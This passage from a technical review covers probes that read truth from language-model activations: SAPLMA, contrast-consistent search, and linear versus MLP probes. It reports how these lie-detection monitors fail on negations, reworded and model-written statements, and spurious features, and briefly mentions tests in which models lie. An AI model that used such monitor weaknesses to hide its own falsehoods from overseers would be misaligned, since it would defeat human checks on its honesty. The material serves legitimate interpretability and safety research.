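| Scientific facts | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated facts, first test | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts, second test | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated companies, first test | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Negated companies, second test | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

Five of the six accuracies in the first test are below 50%, which is about what a classifier would score by guessing. Accuracies as low as 37% suggest that the classifier often responds to the affirmative claim inside the negated one. If "doesn't" had no effect, the classifier would give each negated fact the same answer as the original, and at layer 56 it would be right about 18% of the time, assuming the negated facts are typical of the whole set. The actual accuracy at that layer is between 18% and 50%, so the negation does seem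 to change some answers, but not reliably.

Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the classifiers probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in slightly different ones. They list several candidates, such as being true and containing no negation, being true and commonly believed, or being true and written in the style of Wikipedia. On the original statements, all of these would give nearly the same labels as truth. They compare the classifiers to an image classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by the grass or sand in the picture.

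The failure on negated statements is good evidence about the trained classifiers, but it shows much less about the language model. LLaMA 30b may represent the truth of negated statements in a way that the classifiers had no reason to learn from mostly affirmative examples. The failure is also not clearly due to the classifiers' hidden layers, because linear probes can fail in the same way, as those of Poulis and colleagues did on negated city statements.

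In the second test, the 550 added negations of company statements made up only about 3% of the training data, alongside more than 16,000 statements from the original sets. A classifier could therefore handle the negations badly and still have a low average loss. The added affirmative statements may even have hurt performance on negations, because a network with a million parameters that has memorised "The earth orbits the sun" as true may also give a high score to the negated sentence, which has a similar activation. Levinstein and Herrmann found the results surprisingly poor for so much extra training data, but a more balanced training set would have been a fairer test of whether SAPLMA can learn negation.

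Levinstein and Herrmann also tested only late layers. In Llama 2-7b, SAPLMA's accuracy on affirmative statements is 12 points lower at the last layer than in the middle. When they published a short version of their paper, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, on the forum LessWrong, readers raised this objection. One reader reported that the best probe for Llama-3.3-70b used layer 22 of 80. Negation might therefore cause less trouble in the middle layers of LLaMA 30b, but these experiments can't show whether it does. Contrast-consistent search, which they tested on the same late layers, did little better than chance.

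Levinstein and Herrmann also object more generally to treating a probe's score as the model's own belief. Suppose someone predicts share prices by listening to an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The predictions are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not what the uncle believes. Likewise, training rewards a probe for matching the labels, whatever the language model does with the information. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's condition that a pattern of activations counts as a representation only if the model uses it in its task. SAPLMA's accuracy shows only that the activations contain the information, which is much less than the title of Azaria and Mitchell's paper, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, suggests.

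### False statements that the model finds plausible

Random substitution made some of the false statements in the True-False dataset absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion." In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAPLMA would still work on more plausible false statements.

They first repeated the original experiments with code that Azaria and Mitchell provided on request, training 20 classifiers for each layer. The code showed that SAPLMA reads the last token, a detail the paper had not specified. The average accuracies were all within about two percentage points of the originals, and the best layers were the same. For Llama 2-7b at layer 16, accuracy was 82.8%, against 83.0% in the original paper.

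Servedio and colleagues then made new false statements, using perplexity as a measure of plausibility. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so it is low for text that the language model finds likely. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took a true statement, such as "Tantalum has the symbol Ta", and put every other value of the property into the same template.
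2. They kept the fact only if the true version was among the 10% of versions with the lowest perplexity. This was meant to remove facts that the model did not know.
3. They kept the false versions whose perplexity was less than 1.1 times that of the true one.
4. They drew one of these at random, with a higher chance for versions with lower perplexity.

For tantalum, this gave the symbol Tm instead of the original dataset's Cs. The method needs tables of properties, so it could not generate new scientific facts. It produced 1,570 statements for Llama 2-7b and 1,602 for OPT-6.7b, half of them true. The next table shows the results for Llama 2-7b at layer 16, with classifiers trained on the original statements about other topics.

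| Held-out topic | Original test statements | New test statements | Number of new statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 91.7% | 89.4% | 674 |
| Inventions | 88.5% | 78.9% | 336 |
| Chemical elements | 70.1% | 68.0% | 118 |
| Animals | 78.8% | 58.4% | 116 |
| Companies | 86.7% | 77.7% | 326 |
| Average of the five | 83.2% | 74.5% | |

The average fell by about nine points, and by about seven for OPT-6.7b at layer 20. Part of SAPLMA's original accuracy therefore seems to come from easy false statements. This is clearest for animals, where the drop of 20 points is too large for the small test set to explain.

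The remaining accuracy is good evidence that SAPLMA detects more than likelihood. In the new data, the false statements often have lower perplexity than the true ones, so a classifier that just labeled the more likely text as true would do badly.

The results also cast some doubt on Azaria and Mitchell's explanation for the differences between topics. If SAPLMA did badly on chemical elements because the models lacked the facts, removing the facts they seemed to lack should have raised its accuracy, but accuracy on elements stayed at about 70%. However, the false statements became harder at the same time, which could have cancelled out an improvement, and low perplexity is only a rough sign of knowledge.

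Servedio and colleagues also trained SAPLMA on the new statements. They describe the results as mostly comparable with those from the original training data, although this depends on the layer. For Llama 2-7b, average accuracy rose from 74.5% to 76.9% at layer 16 but fell from 70.8% to 64.2% at layer 24. The new training sets for this model had only 896 to 1,454 statements, far fewer than the original sets, so the drops in accuracy may come from overfitting as well as from the different kind of statement.

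### Statements that the models wrote

SAPLMA is less accurate on sentences written by a language model, which are what a monitor would have to judge. Azaria and Mitchell produced the 245 sentences described earlier by giving OPT-6.7b a true statement and having it write the next sentence. Before any change of threshold, SAPLMA's best accuracy on these sentences was 63.6%, at layer 28 instead of layer 20, a shift they could not explain. The BERT network scored 51.2% and prompting about 50%. GPT-4 judged 84.4% of the same sentences correctly when asked directly, so most of them were not too ambiguous to judge.

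Servedio and colleagues built a much larger set from TriviaQA, a collection of questions from 14 trivia and quiz websites. They sampled ten full-sentence answers to each question and had another language model, GPT-4o mini, compare them with the reference answer. They kept only questions for which about half the answers were correct, so that each question gave both true and false sentences about the same fact, such as "Darth Vader's son is Luke Skywalker" and "Anakin Skywalker is Darth Vader's son". This left 4,978 sentences from Llama 2-7b and 5,242 from OPT-6.7b, about as many as in the True-False dataset.

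SAPLMA was trained on sentences from 13 of the websites and tested on the remaining one. Its best average accuracy was 59.4% for Llama 2-7b, at layer 16, and 58.3% for OPT-6.7b, at layers 20 and 24. Choosing a better threshold did not consistently help. Classifiers trained on the original True-False statements also did poorly.

Rewording a statement can change its score substantially. For Llama 2-7b, "Roquefort cheese is made from sheep's milk" scored 0.79, but the equivalent "The milk of sheep is used to make 'Roquefort Cheese'" scored 0.49. The false claim that Roquefort comes from cow's milk scored higher than either, at 0.85.

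It's hard to know how much of this low accuracy is due to SAPLMA. Servedio and colleagues chose questions with mixed answers because they took the mixture to mean that the model knew the fact but sometimes hallucinated. It could equally mean that the model was guessing between a few plausible answers, in which case its activations might contain little truth information for any probe to find. Labelling mistakes by GPT-4o mini would also lower the measured accuracy, but they can't be the main cause unless they were very common, since a perfect truth classifier would still score 95% if 5% of the sentences were mislabelled.

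Servedio and colleagues made similar sets from TruthfulQA and from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset. When SAPLMA was trained and tested on the same set, its accuracy was 48% to 54% on TruthfulQA and 40% to 56% on SQuAD. These sets are small. The TruthfulQA set for OPT-6.7b has 331 sentences, and only half were available to train a network with more than a million parameters. Overfitting could explain some of the failure, but training on the much larger True-False dataset gave an accuracy of only 46% to 57% on TruthfulQA.

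A linear probe on the same activations would have helped to separate these explanations. If it had scored well above SAPLMA, the MLP's size or training would have been the likely problem. Servedio and colleagues did not train one, so their results do not show whether a simpler probe would have done better on model-written sentences.

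## Contrast-consistent search with linear and nonlinear probes

Logistic regression and SAPLMA learn from labelled statements, so people can train them only on claims they can check. Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They worried that models trained to imitate people would repeat common misconceptions, and that people might be unable to judge the answers of more capable models. CCS uses the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. They expected few other features in a language model to behave this way.

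### From a question to a loss

CCS works as follows:

1. Take a yes-no question and write it out with each answer, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". This is a contrast pair. Nobody marks which half is correct.
2. Run both texts through the language model and save the last token's activation from each, h⁺ for "Yes" and h⁻ for "No".
3. Normalise each side separately, by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every h⁺ and the average "No" activation from every h⁻. Otherwise the biggest difference between the two sides would be the final word.
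4. Apply the same probe to both activations to get two scores between 0 and 1, p⁺ and p⁻.
5. Adjust the probe's weights to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two scores add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which is small when at least one score is close to 0.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
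|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The uninformative pair (0.5 and 0.5) is perfectly consistent, so only the confidence term penalises it.

To answer a new question, the probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and the answer is "yes" if the result is above 0.5. But the first two rows of the table have the same loss, so CCS sorts questions into two groups but doesn't identify which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set. Under this rule, a CCS probe can't score below 50%, and a probe that guessed at random on 400 questions would score about 52% on average. Burns and colleagues also suggest a way to tell the groups apart without labels. If two statements fall in opposite groups, one of them is false, so joining them with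 "and" produces a false statement, and the group CCS puts it in is the false one.

### What a hidden layer changes when there are no labels

The loss depends only on the two scores, so it works with any probe that produces them. Burns and colleagues used a linear probe and remarked that nonlinear projections can also work, but they gave no results for any.

In supervised training, the labels fix the right answer for every training statement, however flexible the probe is. CCS uses no labels, so any function that gives confident and opposite scores to the two statements in each pair has a loss near zero, whether its answers are right or wrong. A probe with a hidden layer can represent more of these functions, and the loss does not favor the one that tracks truth.

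One of these functions detects whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No". Normalisation stops a linear probe from learning it. After step 3, the activations for the "Yes" texts average to zero, as do those for the "No" texts, so the average of w · h + b is b for both sets. A linear probe therefore can't give every "Yes" text a positive value and every "No" text a negative one.

An MLP can still separate the "Yes" activations from the "No" activations after normalisation, because the two sets may differ in ways that don't affect their averages. Suppose the normalised "Yes" activations lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the "No" activations at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both sets have the same mean and the same spread in each coordinate, but an MLP with four ReLU units can compute |x + y| − |x − y|, which is 2 for every "Yes" activation and −2 for every "No" activation. Multiplying this by a large constant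 brings the CCS loss close to zero, even though the probe has only learned to tell "Yes" from "No" and not which answer is true.

### Results with the linear probe

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, which covered film and product reviews, news and encyclopedia topics, whether one text supports or answers another, completing stories, finding causes, yes-no questions about a passage, and physical common sense. They turned each task into a choice between two answers and used about nine different prompts per dataset. Few of these datasets resemble the short factual statements in the True-False dataset, so the results are only indirect evidence about probes for such statements.

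For comparison, they also answered each question from the language model's output probabilities, with a threshold that split the answers evenly between the two options. In another comparison, they ran principal component analysis on the differences between the two normalised activations and classified each question by the sign of its projection onto the top component. The table gives accuracies averaged over datasets and prompts.

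| Model | Model's own answer | CCS | Top component | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 65.7% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 60.8% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 83.7% |

The average excludes a sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS beats the models' own answers by four points on average, but by a little under two points without T5.

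The last column shows that logistic regression, which is also linear but is trained with labels, is 12.5 points more accurate than CCS. The activations therefore contain a good deal of linearly readable information that CCS misses. Reading that information doesn't require a nonlinear probe, and adding a hidden layer would not help the CCS loss pick it out.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting absurd answers at the start of the prompt, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The prefix mostly had little effect on the other models, and correct answers in the prefix had a similar effect to absurd ones. The UnifiedQA result might mean that CCS finds what a model has learned even when the model gives false answers. But correct answers had a similar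 effect, so the unusual prompt may have confused UnifiedQA rather than led it to imitate the false answers.

### Levinstein and Herrmann's tests of both probes

Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS with a linear probe and with an MLP. They used LLaMA 30b and the same late layers as in their tests of SAPLMA, which had failed on negated statements. Each contrast pair consisted of one of their simple sentences about scientific facts or companies and its negation.

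The linear probe had an accuracy of 53% to 56% across the three layers, with a CCS loss of only 0.002 to 0.004, according to *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. The MLP had one hidden layer of 100 units and gave these results:

| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average score, affirmative sentences | Average score, negated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
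| 60 (last) | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |

Neither probe did much better than guessing. At layers 56 and 60, the MLP learned to detect negation, the same kind of shortcut as detecting "Yes" and "No". It gave nearly every affirmative sentence a score close to 1 and nearly every negated one a score close to 0, even though Levinstein and Herrmann had normalised the mean and spread of each side of the pairs. About half the affirmative sentences in these datasets are true, so a probe that labels them all true is right about half the time. At layer 52, the MLP divided the pairs in some other way unrelated to truth.

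The linear probes failed differently from the MLP, by finding low-loss directions unrelated to truth. The first version of the paper attributed the low loss of CCS probes mostly to negation. In the version published in *Philosophical Studies*, Levinstein and Herrmann limit this explanation to the MLP and credit Daniel Filan with pointing out that the linear probes could not separate statements from their negations after normalisation.

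Such directions are easy to find with so little data. The company set gives at most 550 pairs, and an activation in LLaMA 30b has 6,656 numbers, so a linear probe can usually reach a loss close to zero with almost any pattern of answers, just as it can fit shuffled labels. The main exception is giving every affirmative sentence the same answer, which normalisation prevents a linear probe from doing but a probe with a hidden layer can still do. Burns and colleagues trained on all the prompts for a dataset together, usually more than 5,000 pairs, so a linear probe could fit a much smaller share of the possible patterns.

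These accuracies can't show whether LLaMA 30b stores truth nonlinearly, because neither probe was tracking truth. The MLP's accuracy ranged from about six points below the linear probe's to about four points above it. The tests do show that the normalisation CCS depends on can fail when the probe has a hidden layer.

### Other features that minimise the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, argue that the problem goes beyond negation. They prove that any yes-no feature of the questions can reach the lowest possible CCS loss.

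To prove this, let g be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let the probe output p⁺ = g and p⁻ = 1 − g. The consistency term is then [g − (1 − (1 − g))]² = 0. One of the two scores is always 0, so the confidence term is also 0. The probe's answer, the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, is g itself. For n questions there are 2ⁿ possible sets of answers, and all of them have a loss of zero.

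Their second theorem covers probes with scores between 0 and 1. For any trained probe and any set of answers, another probe gives those answers with exactly the same loss. Wherever the original probe's answer differs from the chosen one, the new probe replaces both scores with one minus the score, so 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.1 and 0.9. The proof uses a symmetric confidence term, which also counts scores near 1 as confident. The original term slightly favours low scores, so a probe that always outputs the same number has its lowest loss at 0.4, not 0.5.

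Both theorems treat the probe as an arbitrary function of the text. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a real probe may be unable to express a given feature, or may not learn it in training. With plenty of data, a linear probe can learn only features that the activations encode in a suitable linear way. An MLP can learn these and many others, so in practice the argument applies more strongly to MLPs.

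They then checked whether a linear probe learns irrelevant features in practice. In one experiment, they gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and asked whether each was positive or negative. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, using the same word for both halves of a contrast pair. They trained 50 CCS probes from different random starting weights.

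CCS classified the reviews well when the prompts had no extra word. Adding a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", reduced accuracy on the reviews to about 50%, and many of the probes separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts perfectly. Principal component analysis and k-means clustering, which have no consistency term, also separated the prompts by the random word.

A probe that responded only to "Banana" would have a high loss, because it would give both halves of a pair the same score. Two scores of 0.9, for example, have a loss of 1.45. To have a low loss, the probe must give a high score to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed", and a low score to the other two combinations. A linear probe can do this only if the activations already contain a direction for the combination of the two words, as Chinchilla's apparently did. An MLP might not need such a direction, because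 it could compute the combination from separate representations of each word. It could therefore learn even more features other than truth than a linear probe could, although Farquhar and colleagues didn't test this.

In a more realistic version, the prompt included a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive." CCS then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions was more resistant, and showed a similar effect only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may simply detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the proposed answer, without representing her opinion.

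Logistic regression trained on labels worked well in all their experiments. A linear probe could therefore still find the correct answer, and CCS failed because another feature was more prominent.

### Replies and later versions of CCS

Before Farquhar and colleagues published their paper, Burns had argued that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs is roughly consistent under negation.

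Another possible reply is to add more consistency requirements, as Burns and colleagues suggest. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that even requiring all the laws of probability would not isolate truth. For instance, the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is always 1. They allow that CCS might still find truth if a model represents it prominently enough. Burns and colleagues' results give this some support, since CCS sometimes did well after training on a single contrast pair. One pair can't rule out many directions, so the success must be due more to how the activations are arranged than to the loss.

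*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reformulates linear CCS as an eigenproblem, which yields a set of directions instead of one that depends on the random starting weights. This makes it easier to detect when several features satisfy the consistency requirement, but researchers still have to decide which direction represents truth.

More recent evidence mostly supports Farquhar and colleagues. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic tested unsupervised methods on texts with two features that a probe could predict, only one of which was specified in the prompt. Most methods found the more prominent feature regardless of the prompt. This was political leaning in a collection of political claims and toxicity in a collection of online comments.

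Researchers have changed the loss and the data in CCS more often than the probe. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) tries other training objectives with a linear classifier. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) extends CCS to measure how robustly a model separates statements of opposite polarity, again with a linear probe. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) compares CCS with random, principal-component and supervised probes, all of which score activations along a single direction.

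*How well do truth probes generalise?* compares CCS with seven other methods on Llama-2-13b-chat, using 18 datasets. Supervised methods generalised somewhat better to new datasets than unsupervised ones. All eight methods were linear, though in the comments the post's author called a two-layer MLP "an obvious thing to try". Most of the direct evidence on CCS with an MLP still comes from Levinstein and Herrmann's small experiment.

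## When a nonlinear probe should win

An MLP probe has a real advantage over a linear one only if the activations encode truth in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. Negation is the simplest example, because adding "not" reverses a claim's truth value.

### Truth as a product of two features

Let a = +1 if the things a sentence names belong together, as Zagreb and Croatia do, and a = −1 if they don't. Let p = +1 if the sentence is affirmative and p = −1 if it is negated. The sentence is true when a·p = +1 and false when a·p = −1. Suppose two of an activation's coordinates are a and p, and the activation contains no other information about truth.

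| Sentence | a | p | a·p | a + p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zagreb is in Croatia. | +1 | +1 | +1 (true) | 2 |
| Zagreb is in Japan. | −1 | +1 | −1 (false) | 0 |
| Zagreb is not in Croatia. | +1 | −1 | −1 (false) | 0 |
| Zagreb is not in Japan. | −1 | −1 | +1 (true) | −2 |

No linear rule classifies all four correctly. A linear score has the form w₁a + w₂p + b. The scores of the two true sentences sum to 2b because the terms in a and p cancel, and the same holds for the two false sentences. A perfect rule would need the first sum to be positive and the second to be negative. If the four combinations are equally common, the best linear rule is right 75% of the time. One such rule classifies a sentence as true when a + p is greater than 1. The AUC is 0.5 for any weights, since the scores of both classes lie symmetrically around b. Logistic regression does no better than chance, because the two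 classes have the same mean.

An MLP needs only two ReLU units to separate the true sentences from the false ones. The sum ReLU(a + p) + ReLU(−a − p) equals |a + p|, which is 2 for the true sentences and 0 for the false ones, so |a + p| − 1 gives the required +1 and −1. This beats the best linear rule by 25 points in accuracy and 0.5 in AUC.

Suppose a third coordinate carries the product itself, with a strength of 2 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. A linear probe that reads only this coordinate errs when the noise exceeds two standard deviations in the wrong direction, so its accuracy is about 98% and its AUC is 0.998. An MLP that also uses a and p can improve accuracy by at most about two percentage points, and overfitting could easily cancel that gain. If a and p are as noisy as the product, an MLP that ignores the third coordinate is only 95.6% accurate, because it errs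 whenever exactly one of the two signs is wrong.

The MLP regains its advantage if the product is weak. If the third coordinate's strength equals its noise, that coordinate alone gives 84% accuracy, which leaves up to 16 points for an MLP to gain. Whether a nonlinear probe helps therefore depends on how strongly the language model stores the product in a direction of its own. The model has to compute the product before it can store it, so an early layer might contain a and p but not yet a·p.

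### Truth directions that do not line up

Marks and Tegmark found something close to this in LLaMA-13B. They compared the direction from false statements to true ones in each dataset. The directions for city statements and for their negations were nearly at right angles, and those for "larger than" and "smaller than" were nearly opposite. The number comparisons also fit the product example, if a represents whether the first number is larger and p represents which phrase the sentence uses.

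A little algebra connects these angles to the example. Suppose that a model stores a with strength f along one direction and truth with strength g along another, at right angles to the first. In affirmative sentences a and truth always agree, so the true and false averages differ along the sum of the two directions. In negated sentences a and truth have opposite signs, so the averages differ along the truth direction minus the other one. The cosine of the angle between the two differences is

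(g² − f²) / (g² + f²)

This is 0 when the two strengths are equal, as they seem to be for the city statements, and close to −1 when the model stores *a* much more strongly than truth, as it seems to for the number comparisons. At exactly −1, there would be no truth direction, and the MLP would have its largest advantage over a linear probe.

Marks and Tegmark consider three explanations:

- The model has no truth direction. It represents features such as the size of numbers and the association between cities and countries, and each of these happens to match truth within one dataset.
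- The model represents truth linearly, but in a separate direction for each type of statement, such as negations, conjunctions and comparisons.
- The model has one truth direction, but it also represents other features whose correlation with truth changes from one dataset to another. Marks and Tegmark call this "misalignment from correlational inconsistency".

If there were no truth direction, a linear probe trained on affirmative and negated statements together would fail, but an MLP could combine the features that the model represents. If there is one truth direction and a second direction whose correlation with truth differs between affirmative and negated statements, a linear probe only needs training data that include both types, because the second direction then stops predicting the label. If there are separate truth directions for different types of statement, a single linear probe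 might still work by summing them, provided that each direction is inactive on the other types.

Marks and Tegmark favour the inconsistent correlation explanation, and their evidence that the model has at least one truth direction is fairly good. Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer to other datasets. Probes trained on number comparisons classified translations well, which they could not have done by detecting the size of numbers. Vectors from statements about cities and their negations also changed the model's answers more than vectors from the city statements alone. The evidence against separate truth directions is weaker, since several partly overlapping directions would also allow some transfer.

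More recent results show how strong the companion feature can be. *Represented but misread* (2026) trained a probe on simple statements and applied it to negated ones in two base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. The average score of true statements minus that of false ones, in standard deviations (d′), was −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus. These values correspond to AUCs of about 0.18 and 0.16 if the scores are Gaussian with equal spread. The probe had apparently learned whether the city and the country belong together and ignored the negation. Yet probes could read the truth of every statement in these models almost perfectly, so the models had also stored the product, but the probe could fit its training data without using it.

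The same models sometimes used the wrong feature in their own answers. Apertus tended to rate false negated statements above true ones (d′ = −0.88), and OLMo 2 used the available information only weakly (d′ = 0.80). Later training corrected this. So a probe can find a linear truth signal that the model's output does not reflect.

### The truth and polarity subspace

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this picture into an explicit model. They describe the activation h of statement j in dataset i as approximately

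h = μᵢ + τ t_G + τ pᵢ t_P

Here μᵢ is the average activation for the dataset, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and pᵢ is the polarity. True and false statements separate along the general truth direction t_G in the same way whether or not they contain a negation. Negation reverses the separation along the polarity-sensitive truth direction t_P. In the product example, truth is a·p and p² = 1, so the coefficient τp equals a, and t_P indicates whether the named things belong together.

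The average activations of true and false statements differ along t_G + t_P when the statements are affirmative and along t_G − t_P when they are negated. With labelled statements of both polarities, one can recover t_G as half the sum of these two directions and t_P as half their difference.

A linear probe can read a representation with two truth dimensions, so having two dimensions does not by itself require a nonlinear probe. One example is a representation with t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), after subtracting the dataset averages.

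| Statement | Position | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | (1, 2) | 1 | 5 |
| Affirmative, false | (−1, −2) | −1 | −5 |
| Negated, true | (1, −2) | 1 | −3 |
| Negated, false | (−1, 2) | −1 | 3 |

The vertical line through the origin separates all the true statements from all the false ones. A mass-mean probe trained only on affirmative statements has the direction (1, 2), which classifies those statements correctly but reverses the labels on negated ones. If t_P were as long as t_G, the negated scores would all be zero, and the probe couldn't distinguish true negated statements from false ones. SAPLMA's failure on negated statements fits the same pattern, since training an MLP on affirmative statements also doesn't favor t_G.

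A linear probe can detect truth while ignoring t_P if its weight vector is at right angles to t_P, unless t_G and t_P lie on the same line. Negation may also shift the activations in ways unrelated to truth. Subtracting the dataset average helps correct for this, but a monitor doesn't know which dataset a new sentence comes from, so it can't tell which average to subtract. Bürger and colleagues' classifier, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), handles this by projecting the activation onto t_G and onto a direction that detects negation, then fitting a logistic regression to the two numbers. The second number lets the threshold differ between affirmative and negated statements. TTPD is still a linear probe, because it classifies statements using a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant.

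*Truth is Universal* found the two-dimensional structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B, and TTPD classified 94% of simple statements correctly. The paper also tested 52 more realistic scenarios in which the model itself lied or answered truthfully after some preliminary text. Bürger's forum summary of the paper gives accuracies on these scenarios of 95% (±2) for TTPD, 79% (±8) for logistic regression and 73% (±12) for contrast-consistent search. Logistic regression is also linear, so a better choice of linear direction seems to have improved accuracy by about 16 points without any nonlinearity.

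*Social Priors* (2026) estimated t_G from city statements, translations and the negations of both, with 354 statements of each kind. t_G reached an AUC of 1.0 within the affirmative statements and within the negated ones. On 200 new statements, the AUC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00 across 15 models. The probes would work less well as monitors than one would expect from these AUCs, because at a 1% false positive rate the median probe identified only half of the positive class.

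Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured the geometry in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using four versions of each fact. The truth direction derived from affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where the general direction had an AUC of 0.954. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415, which by the formula above would make the polarity-sensitive part about 1.6 times as strong as the general part.

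Another of Vicidomini's results agrees with this. He took pairs of true and false statements of both polarities and looked for the direction in which their activations differed most, without labeling which statements were negated. That direction had a cosine of 0.96 with t_P and only 0.16 with t_G. A method that looks for the largest difference between true and false statements would therefore find a direction that represents whether the named things belong together, even though a weaker direction in the same activations represents the truth value.

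Whether t_G represents truth itself is less certain. A reader of Bürger's summary suggested that t_G might be a mixture of other features, such as one that is present in true statements, except in French, where it is present in false ones. Bürger replied that he could not rule this out, but that t_G had worked on new topics, new types of statement, realistic scenarios and sentences ending in "!" instead of a full stop. This objection concerns generalisation and would also apply to an MLP trained on the same statements.

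Some researchers find even more dimensions, but a larger number of directions is not evidence for curvature. A linear probe on 4,096 numbers can combine as many directions as necessary, as long as one flat surface separates the classes. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained separate probes for "is true" and "is false" on 16 models and found that the two directions were not exact opposites. This is partly to be expected when some statements are neither true nor false, because each probe then has to separate its class from two others. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) looks for sets of directions that change how a model treats true and false propositions, and warns that linear methods may only approximate the real structure.

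### Do models store exclusive-or combinations linearly?

The product a·p is −1 when exactly one of its factors is +1, a pattern called exclusive-or (XOR). Computing the XOR of truth and negation is useful to a model, but it would be surprising if models also computed XORs of unrelated features. If they did, linear probes could read many combinations that seem to require an MLP.

Samuel Marks tested this in a 2024 forum post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, after doubting a claim by Rohin Shah. He took the city statements and their negations and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each text then had three yes-no features: whether it started with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether the statement was true. He trained a linear probe for each feature and for each exclusive-or of features, using layer 14 activations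 of LLaMA-2-13B at the final full stop.

Marks found that a linear probe could almost perfectly classify the exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not", which nobody would expect a model to need. He got similar results for every combination he tried. He then split the statements into negated and affirmative groups and subtracted each group's average activation from the activations in that group. After this, linear probes could no longer detect "not", but they could still read its exclusive-or with the other features.

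One possible explanation is chance. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), randomly initialised networks already make many functions of their input linearly readable, so a probe may detect something that the trained model never uses. Marks tested this by shuffling the weights of LLaMA-2-13B. Linear probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but their accuracy on the exclusive-or of the two was no better than 75%, the limit for a linear rule that has only the two separate features. The exclusive-or therefore seems to be linearly readable in the real model because of what the model learned in training.

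Some probes on the shuffled model scored well below 50%, which puzzled readers. The likely cause was the way Marks split the data. If five of ten statements about India are true and the training set happens to get most of the true ones, the test set gets most of the false ones, so a probe that learns "India means true" does worse than guessing. He repeated the test with 10,000 texts, partly to check that such low scores did not recur. The same problem can affect any comparison of probes on a small balanced dataset, and it lowers scores more for probes that memorise more.

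Other attempts gave mixed results. One reader put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of Amazon reviews and trained probes on an unnamed model. The probes were at least 90% accurate on the name and on the sentiment, but at most 75% accurate on their exclusive-or. Another reader tested Pythia-70m, a very small model, and exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training. Neither reader reported a full study, but their results show that linear exclusive-or directions do not appear everywhere.

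The number of dimensions also limits what linear probes can read. A commenter used a theorem by Jürgen Forster to show that a representation needs at least 2^(N/2) dimensions for linear probes to read the exclusive-or of every subset of N features. LLaMA-2-13B's 5,120 dimensions are therefore enough for at most 24 features. There are far fewer combinations of two features, so the limit does not rule out what Marks found, but linear probes must be unable to read some of the more complicated combinations.

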